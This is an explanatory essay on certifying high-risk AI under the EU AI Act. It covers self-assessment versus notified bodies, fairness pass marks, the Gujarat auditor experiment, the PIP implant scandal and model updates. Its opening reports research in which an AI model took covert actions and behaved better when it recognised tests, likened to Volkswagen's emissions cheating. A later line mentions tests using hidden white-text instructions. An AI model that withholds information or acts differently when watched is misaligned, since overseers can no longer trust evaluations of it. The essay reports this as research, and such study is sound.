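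AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to its task. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They then found that the model behaved better when it thought it was being tested than when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests, and the researchers could not say how much would last in ordinary use. In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, a group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

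Product regulators have already encountered products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, so an honest provider may not know about it.

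Running more trials doesn't solve this, because even three million clean conversations are weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use if it recognised them as tests and behaved differently. Researchers exposed the Volkswagen case by measuring exhaust fumes from cars on the road, and the equivalent for AI is to examine systems in real use. JTC 21's risk-management draft has a section on testing in real-world conditions, but such tests expose real people to a system whose safety is still in question. The problem is much smaller for some products. Software that only analyses brain scans doesn't recognise tests, but a CV tool built on a general-purpose model may inherit whatever that model has learned about them.

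### Whether discrimination can have a pass mark

So far the difficulty has been to measure how often a system fails. With discrimination, people also disagree about what failure is.

In 1978 US federal agencies adopted the "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the CV tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the tool passes, but it would fail if it shortlisted only 23 women. An assessor can run this test in an afternoon, and a provider knows in advance what ratio to aim for.

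But a tool can fail the rule even if it makes no mistakes by its own measure. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the recruiters rate 50 of the first group and 30 of the second as suitable. A tool that agrees with the recruiters about everyone shortlists 50 and 30, a ratio of 0.6. To reach 0.8 while keeping all 50 from the first group, it has to shortlist 10 people from the second whom the recruiters thought unsuitable. The test data can't show whether the recruiters were right about those 10 people, so it can't show whether shortlisting them is fair.

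EU law doesn't set a fixed ratio. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court might accept a strength test for firefighters that far fewer women than men pass, but reject the same test for office work. Critics of a pass mark argue that courts and legislators should make this judgement, and that a committee of technical experts has neither the training nor the mandate to do so.

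The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, takes a similar view of labour rights. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, it insists that standards should remain technical tools and should not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. This distinction is hard to apply to the CV tool, because the choice of an error measure looks technical but determines who gets an interview.

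Others think standards can help here. The consumer organisation ANEC wants to replace harmonised standards in the long run, but it helped to write EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a way to turn legal requirements into verifiable processes and strengthen safeguards against unfair AI. For a report on high-risk AI, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed providers, users and experts in areas such as employment and policing. ETUC's newsletter cites the report as showing that an approach based on fundamental rights is feasible. Without a standard, a provider still has to choose a measure of fairness, and it will probably do so in private.

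JTC 21's drafts mostly set out procedures. The draft on bias covers ways to measure and treat bias, but only bias that the provider or the employer did not intend. The risk-management draft has a non-binding annex on setting criteria for acceptable interference with fundamental rights. The quality-management draft recommends consulting the people a system may harm, and gives hiring tools as a case where consulting workers is essential. Because this is a recommendation, a provider could follow the draft's binding clauses without consulting any workers.

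If the provider sets the criteria, it matters who writes the rules for setting them. JTC 21 had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in 2025, and its ongoing projects are confidential. The German edition of the risk-management draft costs at least €173.40. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. More openness would let outsiders see how the committee chose its measures of bias, but they could still disagree with the choice.

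A numerical limit is easier to defend as a reason to fail a tool than as a reason to pass it. A tool that shortlists half as many women as men needs an explanation under any theory of fairness. But a tool that shortlists 24 women for every 30 men meets the four-fifths rule even if it rejects every woman who took a year off to have a child.

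## Who does the checking and who pays

The CV tool's provider chooses a measure of fairness, runs the test and decides whether its own tool has passed. The maker of the stroke software must use a notified body, but chooses that body and pays its fees. In both cases, a company that profits when the system passes has some influence over the result.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment compared

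A provider knows things about its system that an outsider may never find out. Its engineers have the training data, the records of past failures and a fair idea of where they took shortcuts. They can test a new version overnight and fix a fault the next morning. A notified body must first agree a contract, learn how the system works and request the evidence it wants. Under the AI Act, it can get access to the trained model only as a last resort.

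But the provider also has the most to lose from a bad result. Suppose the CV tool's engineers discover, a week before launch, that it ranks women with career breaks too low. Fixing the fault would delay the launch and reduce sales. Ignoring it would not hurt the provider unless somebody noticed, and rejected applicants would find that hard to do. Self-assessment is less worrying for a packaging machine, because if it crushes a hand there will be an injured worker, an accident report and probably a lawsuit.

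An outside assessor costs more and takes longer than an internal check, but the provider gets a second opinion from people who didn't build the system and may have seen the same fault in other companies' products. The value of that opinion depends on who hires the assessor.

| | Self-assessment | Outside assessor hired by the provider | Outside assessor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|---|
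| Who gains from a pass | The provider | The provider, and an assessor who wants to keep the client | The provider |
| Cost | Staff time | Staff time and a fee | Staff time, a fee or levy, and the cost of running the scheme |
| Speed | As fast as the provider's own tests | Depends on the assessor's queue | Depends on the queue, and the provider can't switch to a faster assessor |
| Access to the system | Full, except for parts from suppliers | What the law and the contract allow | What the law allows |

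### When the maker chooses the assessor

A notified body that fails a system may lose the client, and other providers may hear that it is difficult. EU product law bars notified bodies from linking their staff's pay to the results of assessments, but the body itself still earns more if its clients come back. A provider can't apply to two bodies at once, but it can apply first to one known for being easygoing.

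Suppose an assessor makes a profit of €10,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five years if the system passes. Failing the system then costs the assessor €50,000. If there is a 2% chance that anyone will discover an undeserved pass, granting one loses the assessor money on average only if discovery would cost it more than €2.5 million (50,000 ÷ 0.02). If the chance is 20%, the threshold falls to €250,000. More frequent checks on the assessor therefore make a large difference, as does any arrangement that stops its income from depending on the result.

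### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried both remedies on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and files a report with the state regulator.

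The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

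The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

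Towards the end, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks put the figure at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

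Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of their particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

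The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants less than 50% over it.

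The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have done much without the back-checks, because auditors could have pocketed the money. The experiment lasted only two years, and the auditors and the people checking them might have started to collude if it had run longer. A tentative calculation put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but the researchers call these numbers far from definitive.

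### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same for AI, and the remedy could be similar. A public authority could assign assessors to providers, pay them from a levy and have a second assessor repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating tests would be easier than in Gujarat, where waste water changes from day to day. Two assessors can test the same version of an AI system, provided somebody keeps a copy and the provider has to grant access to it.

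Changing who pays can make assessors more honest, but the harder problem is that they have no agreed way to test a hiring tool. Pollution auditors had standard methods and legal limits, so they could have measured the particles correctly, and many chose not to. Two honest assessors of the CV tool might pick different measures of fairness and reach opposite conclusions, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either had cheated. A bonus for matching the second assessor's result would reward the first for guessing which method the second would use.

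Random assignment also needs a good supply of interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day. An AI assessor may need weeks to understand a complicated system, and changing assessors every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where getting to know a client is expensive.

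EU law gives assessors some independence from companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. The Commission delegates any outside assessment to a notified body, and can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. However, the provider pays the body directly, and the EU's 2026 amendment does not require random selection or back-checks. In most other cases, the provider still chooses its assessor.

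### The PIP breast implants

An outside assessor can also fail because it examines the wrong things. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Around 2000, its managers began filling some with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. About 300,000 women received PIP implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

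The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP had hired. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP at its factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and approved PIP each time. It never physically inspected an implant or audited PIP's business records.

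PIP kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of those records and falsified invoices to make it look like it had bought enough medical gel. It also mixed good and bad implants at random, so even a woman who knew she had a PIP implant couldn't tell which gel was inside without having it removed. The scandal broke in 2010, after doctors noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often (Euronews, 2021). PIP went bankrupt the same year, and its managers later received prison sentences.

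TÜV Rheinland had mainly assessed PIP's design file and its quality system. That can work when a company is trying to follow the rules and makes mistakes, but PIP was deliberately making a different product from the one in its documents. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out that certification largely depends on companies' willingness to follow the rules, and that announced visits are very unlikely to expose a fraud like this one.

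### What the courts decided

Because PIP had no money left, many women sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and wanted €40,000 in compensation. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the Medical Devices Directive required a notified body to do.

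In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies were involved in order to protect the people who use medical devices, but that national law determined whether those people could claim damages.

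This gives an assessor an awkward incentive to look at less, since it will then find less evidence that it has to act on. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June. The court held that TÜV Rheinland neither knew nor should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a court in Toulon held that it was, partly because it should have reacted when US regulators acted against PIP in 2000. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015 and considered the American findings irrelevant. In February 2021, though, judges in Aix ordered the company to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), they ruled that it should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made.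 A Paris appeal court also found TÜV Rheinland negligent that May. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that France's highest civil court held in two 2024 rulings that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections, or inspections that the circumstances called for.

TÜV Rheinland stresses how sophisticated the fraud was, and notes in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that French criminal courts found the company to be a victim of PIP. The company could still have been negligent, because a fraudster can deceive an assessor who should have looked harder.

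The Commission proposed a new medical-device law in 2012, and lawmakers adopted it in 2017. Notified bodies must now make the unannounced visits mentioned earlier and test a sample of devices or of production during them. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, their regular checks must also cover essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the amounts bought with the amounts in the finished devices. The judges in Aix thought TÜV Rheinland should have made this comparison.

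The stroke software's maker faces unannounced visits because its product is a medical device. Annex VII of the AI Act does not require such visits, so a notified body may announce every visit to the face-recognition provider. That provider could submit one version of its system for assessment and sell another, much as PIP did with its gel.

### Who is ready to assess AI

Organisations become notified bodies under the AI Act much as they do for toys. A national authority checks that an applicant is independent and competent, then notifies the Commission and the other member states.

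The Commission must publish a list of the bodies that countries have designated. In late 2026, the length of that list is a poor measure of capacity because the high-risk rules don't apply yet and many existing notified bodies still have over a year to seek designation. A designation also doesn't show how many systems a body could assess in a year. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because national arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which is better evidence of a shortage.

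BSI is a British certification group whose Dutch company is a notified body for several kinds of product, including medical devices. It sells assessments, so it would profit from a larger role for notified bodies. In a position paper on the draft amendment, BSI (2026) described the problem in more detail and argued that notified bodies should be a core part of the oversight of systems built on general-purpose models, rather than an option for the Commission. The final law went some way towards this by requiring the Commission to delegate such assessments.

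BSI's description of the skills gap is more persuasive because it is less flattering to its own industry. National authorities approved notified bodies for medical devices before the AI Act existed, so they checked whether staff could assess medical devices but not whether they understood AI. BSI says these earlier approvals did not fully cover subjects such as training data, bias, logs and human oversight. A notified body also needs legal expertise, strong cybersecurity and the ability to run its own tests.

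The temporary power for existing bodies to assess AI in regulated products solves a legal problem but doesn't give them new skills. The single application may also help less than it seems because, as BSI pointed out, medical device law did not provide for one.

BSI wanted authorities to treat approval under the AI Act as an extension of a body's existing approval and review only its AI-specific skills. This would save BSI money but also free officials to examine what is new. BSI also asked for fixed starting dates, because uncertainty about when the rules would apply discouraged investment in staff and procedures. Lawmakers fixed the dates and restored notified bodies' power to test the data behind AI in regulated products, which BSI had also requested.

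### What an assessment might cost

In the memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Verification would add roughly 2% to 4% to the cost of the system. These figures are forecasts, made before anyone had written the standards or carried out an assessment under the Act.

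The upper figure, €7,500, looks low for an assessor who does much testing. An expert needs 250 hours to judge 3,000 chatbot answers. Spending the whole fee on that work would pay €30 an hour and leave nothing for reading the documentation, examining the training data or visiting the company. The fee might cover a check of documents. In Gujarat, an audit price below the cost of taking the measurements was a sign that auditors weren't taking them, and buyers of AI assessments should be similarly suspicious of unusually low prices.

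Small companies feel these costs most. A €7,500 fee is trivial for a provider that sells its tool to a thousand employers but may matter to one with three customers. Self-assessment also costs a small company money, since it has to find or train someone who knows how to do it.

### The case for independent testing centres

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper that proposed compulsory outside assessment for high-risk AI. In a submission posted by the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues urged the Commission not to weaken this proposal (*Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, 2020). The final AI Act nevertheless left most of the listed high-risk uses to self-assessment.

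In their submission, the researchers gave three reasons why self-assessment wouldn't be enough. Small companies would be at a disadvantage if each had to build its own system for assessing AI. Developers often aren't experts in the harm their products can do, so it would be better to build up that expertise in dedicated testing centres. And the researchers objected to companies "marking their own homework" because self-assessment had failed before, citing Volkswagen, Boeing, Google and Amazon.

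The argument about expertise is the most convincing of these. A centre that tests fifty hiring tools will learn more about how they fail than a provider that tests only its own. The Volkswagen example is weaker, because the company's software would also have fooled an independent laboratory running the same emissions test. The Boeing example is stronger, because US regulators had let the company's own employees carry out parts of the 737 MAX's safety certification before two of the aircraft crashed.

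Belfield and colleagues wanted the centres to have access to code and training data where necessary, under strict confidentiality. They also wanted developers to record how much computing power they used. An auditor could compare that record with the computing power the company actually had, much as one might compare the gel PIP bought with the implants it made. A large gap might reveal unreported work.

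They also proposed that the centres advise companies, especially small ones, before, during and after the assessment, which would bring back a conflict of interest. An assessor who has told a provider how to fix its CV tool will find it awkward to fail the tool a month later. The AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that would compromise their independence. This seems right, even though small companies must then find advice elsewhere.

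The main objection to the centres is that not enough people can do the work. If every hiring tool needed an outside assessment in December 2027, providers could face long queues, and overstretched assessors might approve systems they hadn't properly examined. A small company might run out of money while it waited. Self-assessment avoids the queue partly by giving the work to thousands of providers who may be no better qualified to do it.

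The shortage is also partly a result of the law. Providers of hiring tools don't have to use notified bodies, so notified bodies have little reason to recruit experts on those tools. Yet the Commission must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity before it extends outside assessment to uses such as hiring. It could encourage them to build that capacity by announcing a start date several years ahead, so that assessors knew they would have customers, and could limit the initial demand by starting with a sample of tools. If it also assigned the assessors and had others repeat some of their tests, it would find out early whether competent assessors reach the same verdict on the same tool.

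## What happens when a marked system changes or fails

Even if two assessors agree about the CV tool, their verdict applies only to the version they tested. A toy rabbit stays much the same until it wears out, but the CV tool's provider may change its software every few weeks, and the mark on the login page looks the same after each update.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change after sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changing the CV tool's colour scheme wouldn't qualify, but adding a function that recommends which employees to dismiss would, because the provider never assessed the tool for that purpose.

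Most updates fall in between. Almost any change to the ranking alters its accuracy a little, and the Act doesn't specify how large the effect must be or whether an improvement counts. Its preamble gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, which suggests a low threshold. The Commission has to issue guidelines on this.

If a system keeps learning after sale, its changes don't count as substantial, and so don't require a new assessment, when the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. For example, if the CV tool adjusts its ranking every month based on recruiters' decisions, the provider could document how much the ranking may change and which tests each new version must pass.

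The face-recognition provider must tell its notified body, if it used one, about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The CV tool's provider makes the same decision alone, and calling a change minor saves it time and money.

Certificates also expire after at most four or five years, and the provider must pass a reassessment to renew one. A notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix it in time. An expiry date is useful even if the software never changes, because the conditions in which it is used change. But four years is a long time in AI. A certificate issued in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, could have lasted until December 2026.

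The CV tool has no certificate, and its provider's declaration has no expiry date. The provider has to repeat the assessment only if it makes a substantial modification to the tool.

### A new model inside an old tool

Suppose the CV tool gets its mark in January 2028. In June, the supplier of its general-purpose model announces that it will switch the model off in September and offers a newer one. The tool's purpose and screens will stay the same, but a different model will read every CV.

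The supplier doesn't have to reassess the CV tool, but it needs the written agreement with the tool's provider on information and access. The European Union's 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. A sensible agreement would also guarantee several months' notice and a period when both models are available for comparison.

The tool's provider has to decide whether the replacement is a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Since the tool's purpose hasn't changed, the answer depends on whether the replacement affects compliance. The provider can judge this only by testing, which means repeating much of the original assessment.

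Suppose 400 of the provider's 1,000 test CVs come from suitable applicants, and the provider's own standard requires the tool to rank 90% of those 400 in the top half.

| Suitable applicants ranked in the top half | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 368 (92%) | 376 (94%) |
| The 40 with a career break | 36 (90%) | 30 (75%) |
| The other 360 | 332 (92%) | 346 (96%) |

The new model is better overall and meets the 90% standard, but it does worse for people who took a career break, many of whom are likely to be women. Forty CVs are too few to confirm the drop, so the provider should test the model on more. If the drop is real, the provider can hardly argue that the change doesn't affect compliance.

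A cautious provider would treat any replacement of the model as a substantial modification, because its earlier evidence, such as tests with instructions hidden in white text, came from the old model. The provider would repeat the self-assessment, still without needing a notified body, update the technical documentation and the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and sign a new declaration.

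The employer doesn't have to reassess the tool, but it should check its own settings. If it automatically rejects applicants who score below 70 and the new model gives lower scores, it will reject more people even though its policy hasn't changed. But if the tool lets customers choose the model, an employer that installs one the provider never assessed may have made a substantial modification, in which case the employer becomes the provider and has to do the assessment.

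It is less clear whether the provider could have avoided all this by planning. The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in the original assessment. However, the Act's specific rule on predetermined changes covers systems that continue to learn, and replacing a model isn't learning. A statement in the documentation that the model may change would give an authority nothing to check. The provider would have a better argument if the documentation listed tests that any new model must pass, with separate limits for groups such as people with career breaks.

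An older CV tool that is lawfully on sale without a mark loses its exemption if its design changes significantly, and replacing its model probably counts as a significant change. When a supplier retires a popular model, many older tools could therefore come under the Act at once.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use, following a monitoring plan that is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to impose a standard template for these plans. The European Union replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for the CV tool begin. Providers will be able to design plans that suit them, but authorities will find the plans harder to compare.

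A provider must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

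These deadlines suit accidents better than discrimination. If the stroke software misses a bleed and the patient dies, there is a date and a medical record. If the CV tool ranks women with career breaks too low, it may do so for months without any event that looks like an incident. The time limit doesn't start running until the provider learns of the problem, so a provider that monitors badly may have little to report.

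A rejected applicant can complain to the authority, but she can't see how the tool ranked other people. Under the amended Act, a public body that enforces discrimination law can request the tool's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider if necessary.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get future changes approved together with the device. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022.

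The maker of the stroke software might plan to retrain the model twice a year on scans from new brands of scanner. The plan could require each version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a separate set of 2,000 scans, and at least 93% of those in each brand's scans. The maker would not release a version that missed either target.

An outsider must approve this plan, whereas the CV tool's provider would write its own limits. The American approach would transfer quite easily to hiring tools if there were an assessor to approve such plans.

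A plan still covers only changes that the maker can describe. Retraining on scans from a new machine is easy to describe, but replacing the model with one that doesn't exist yet is not. The tests can also become less reliable with reuse. If the maker tries dozens of versions on the same 2,000 scans and releases the best one each time, it will gradually select versions that suit those scans, even if it never trains on them. A good plan therefore needs a supply of new test data.

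### Learner plates for medical AI in Britain

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published 44 recommendations in September, a year after the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical-device regulator, set it up. The commission found that as devices become more adaptive, it becomes less practical to identify and check their changes before sale, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It wants the MHRA to create a way to authorise changes in advance, much as the FDA does. An MHRA representative had presented change control plans to the commissioners in March, according to the commission's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026).

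The commission also proposed staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Healthcare providers that can show they are ready for a new model would first use it under close supervision. The model would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in real use. For example, the stroke software might begin in five hospitals where a radiologist also reads every scan.

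Change control plans have a weakness because nobody can foresee everything a new model will do in a busy hospital. Staged authorisation addresses this, but it puts the first patients at risk. It also needs a final test with a known standard, like the one a learner driver takes. Otherwise a popular product could stay in the supervised stage indefinitely, or leave it because hospitals had come to depend on the product.

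The commission wants monitoring to continue after authorisation, throughout a device's working life. One hospital can't do this well alone. Suppose a hospital sees 200 strokes a year and an update raises the share that the software misses from 5% to 10%. The expected number of misses rises from 0.8 a month to 1.7, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 50 such hospitals, it rises from about 42 a month to 83, which is very unlikely to be chance.

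Pooling the figures works only if everyone knows which version each hospital was using. If half the hospitals had not installed the update, the combined figures would understate the problem. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the commission recommended version control for deployed devices. The commission also found that makers had themselves placed many AI devices in the lowest risk class, which left regulators with a limited understanding of the risks. It thought some of these devices may need more oversight before use.

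The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Robinson reports in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) that the MHRA was to publish draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026, and that a full plan is due by spring 2027. But the government promised only to explore staged authorisation. The MHRA has opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory methods with developers. This phase will focus on monitoring after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Hospitals will have to do much of the work. Jennifer Dixon, whose Health Foundation did research for the commission, thinks the real test is whether the health service has the capacity and skills to do it.

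The CV tool would be harder to monitor, because rejected applicants never start the job. An employer could interview a few low-ranked applicants at random and see how many were suitable. The AI Act doesn't require this, and most employers would probably rather not pay for it.

### How authorities take a system off the market

An authority can order the provider of a CE-marked system to correct the system or stop supplying it, but it cannot revoke the mark, because no authority issues it.

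Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation and training data, and its source code if other ways of checking compliance have failed. EU law also lets them inspect without warning and obtain products under a false identity. An official could pose as a small employer, subscribe to the CV tool and submit invented CVs. This is especially useful if the system might behave differently when it detects an official assessment.

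If a marked system breaks the rules and poses a risk, the national authority gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the other member states. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the other member states must take similar action. An authority can also order changes to a marked system that meets every requirement but still proves dangerous.

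For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, and the European Union extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" in 2026. A CV-tool provider with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. If it had a 5% chance of being caught skipping a reassessment, its expected fine would be at most €3,000, which could be less than the cost of the reassessment. The threat of losing its only product would probably deter it more.

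### What recall means for software

A maker recalls a toy rabbit by asking parents to return it. Under the AI Act, recalling a system can also mean taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal only stops further supply, so if the authority had the CV tool withdrawn but not recalled, existing customers could keep using their copies.

When software runs on the provider's server, the provider can recall it within minutes by blocking access or restoring an earlier version for every customer at once. But a safe earlier version may no longer be available. For example, the CV tool's provider can't restore the version it originally assessed if the supplier has already switched off the model that version used. The provider should also keep a copy of the faulty version so that investigators can test it.

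If customers run the software on their own computers, the provider may be able to send an update or cancel a licence, but neither will reach a computer that never goes online. A published model is even harder to recall. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its chatbot disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone who had downloaded DeepSeek's openly published models could still run them.

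A quick software recall may also fail to fix the problem. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, using an update sent over the internet, because their Autopilot software did too little to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, after crashes involving updated cars, US regulators began investigating whether the update was enough.

Recalling the CV tool would not give rejected applicants the interviews they missed. The employer could use its logs to find the people affected and reconsider them, but by then somebody else would probably have taken the job.

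### What the figures on unsafe products show

EU countries sent 4,137 alerts about dangerous consumer products through their shared warning system in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2022. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of them and toys for 15%. The alerts help authorities find and remove particular products, but they don't measure how often CE-marked goods fail.

Cosmetics, the largest group, don't carry the CE mark. The toy alerts include products that lack the mark or display it unlawfully. One alert can cover a single importer's small batch or a product sold in millions. The number of alerts also depends on how thoroughly authorities check products.

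Targeted inspections, such as the 2025 check of toys and small electronics on online marketplaces, have a similar problem, because their failure rate can't be applied to the whole market. Suppose 10,000 models of toy are on sale, and inspectors test the 200 that look most suspicious and find that 100 are dangerous. Half of the tested models failed, but the share of dangerous models on the whole market could be as low as 1%, if the inspectors found all of them, or in theory as high as 99%, if every untested model is also dangerous. If the inspectors had chosen the 200 at random and found four dangerous ones, they could have estimated the rate for the whole market at about 2%.

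Drawing a random sample requires a list of everything on sale, and no such list exists for toys. The AI Act creates one for most of the listed high-risk uses by requiring providers to register their systems in the EU database. An authority could pick 50 registered hiring tools at random every year, test them and publish how many failed. Providers that claim an exemption must register too, so the authority could also check a sample of those claims.

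### Who enforces the AI Act

EU countries had to name their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Spain has a new agency for AI, Italy divided the work between its digital and cybersecurity agencies, and Ireland spread it across existing regulators.

The AI Office directly supervises some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. It would supervise a CV tool sold by the model's own developer, while a national authority would supervise one that a small company built on someone else's model. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

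The AI Act's high-risk requirements and CE marking duty don't apply yet, so no authority can have penalised a provider for breaching them. For now, authorities can enforce only other parts of the Act, such as the bans and the rules for general-purpose models.

The AI Office's procedure for cases involving AI systems was still a draft in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports the draft's rules on enforcement time limits and access to case files, but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Such third parties could include a former engineer who knows that an update made a hiring tool worse.

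## Other schemes and proposals for certifying AI

An engineer who knows that her employer hid a failed safety test of its general-purpose AI model can report this to the EU AI Office through a secure whistleblower tool. The office could investigate, but such models have no CE mark or certificate for it to withdraw. Employers can look for the mark on a CV-screening tool that uses one of these models.

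### What applies to general-purpose models instead

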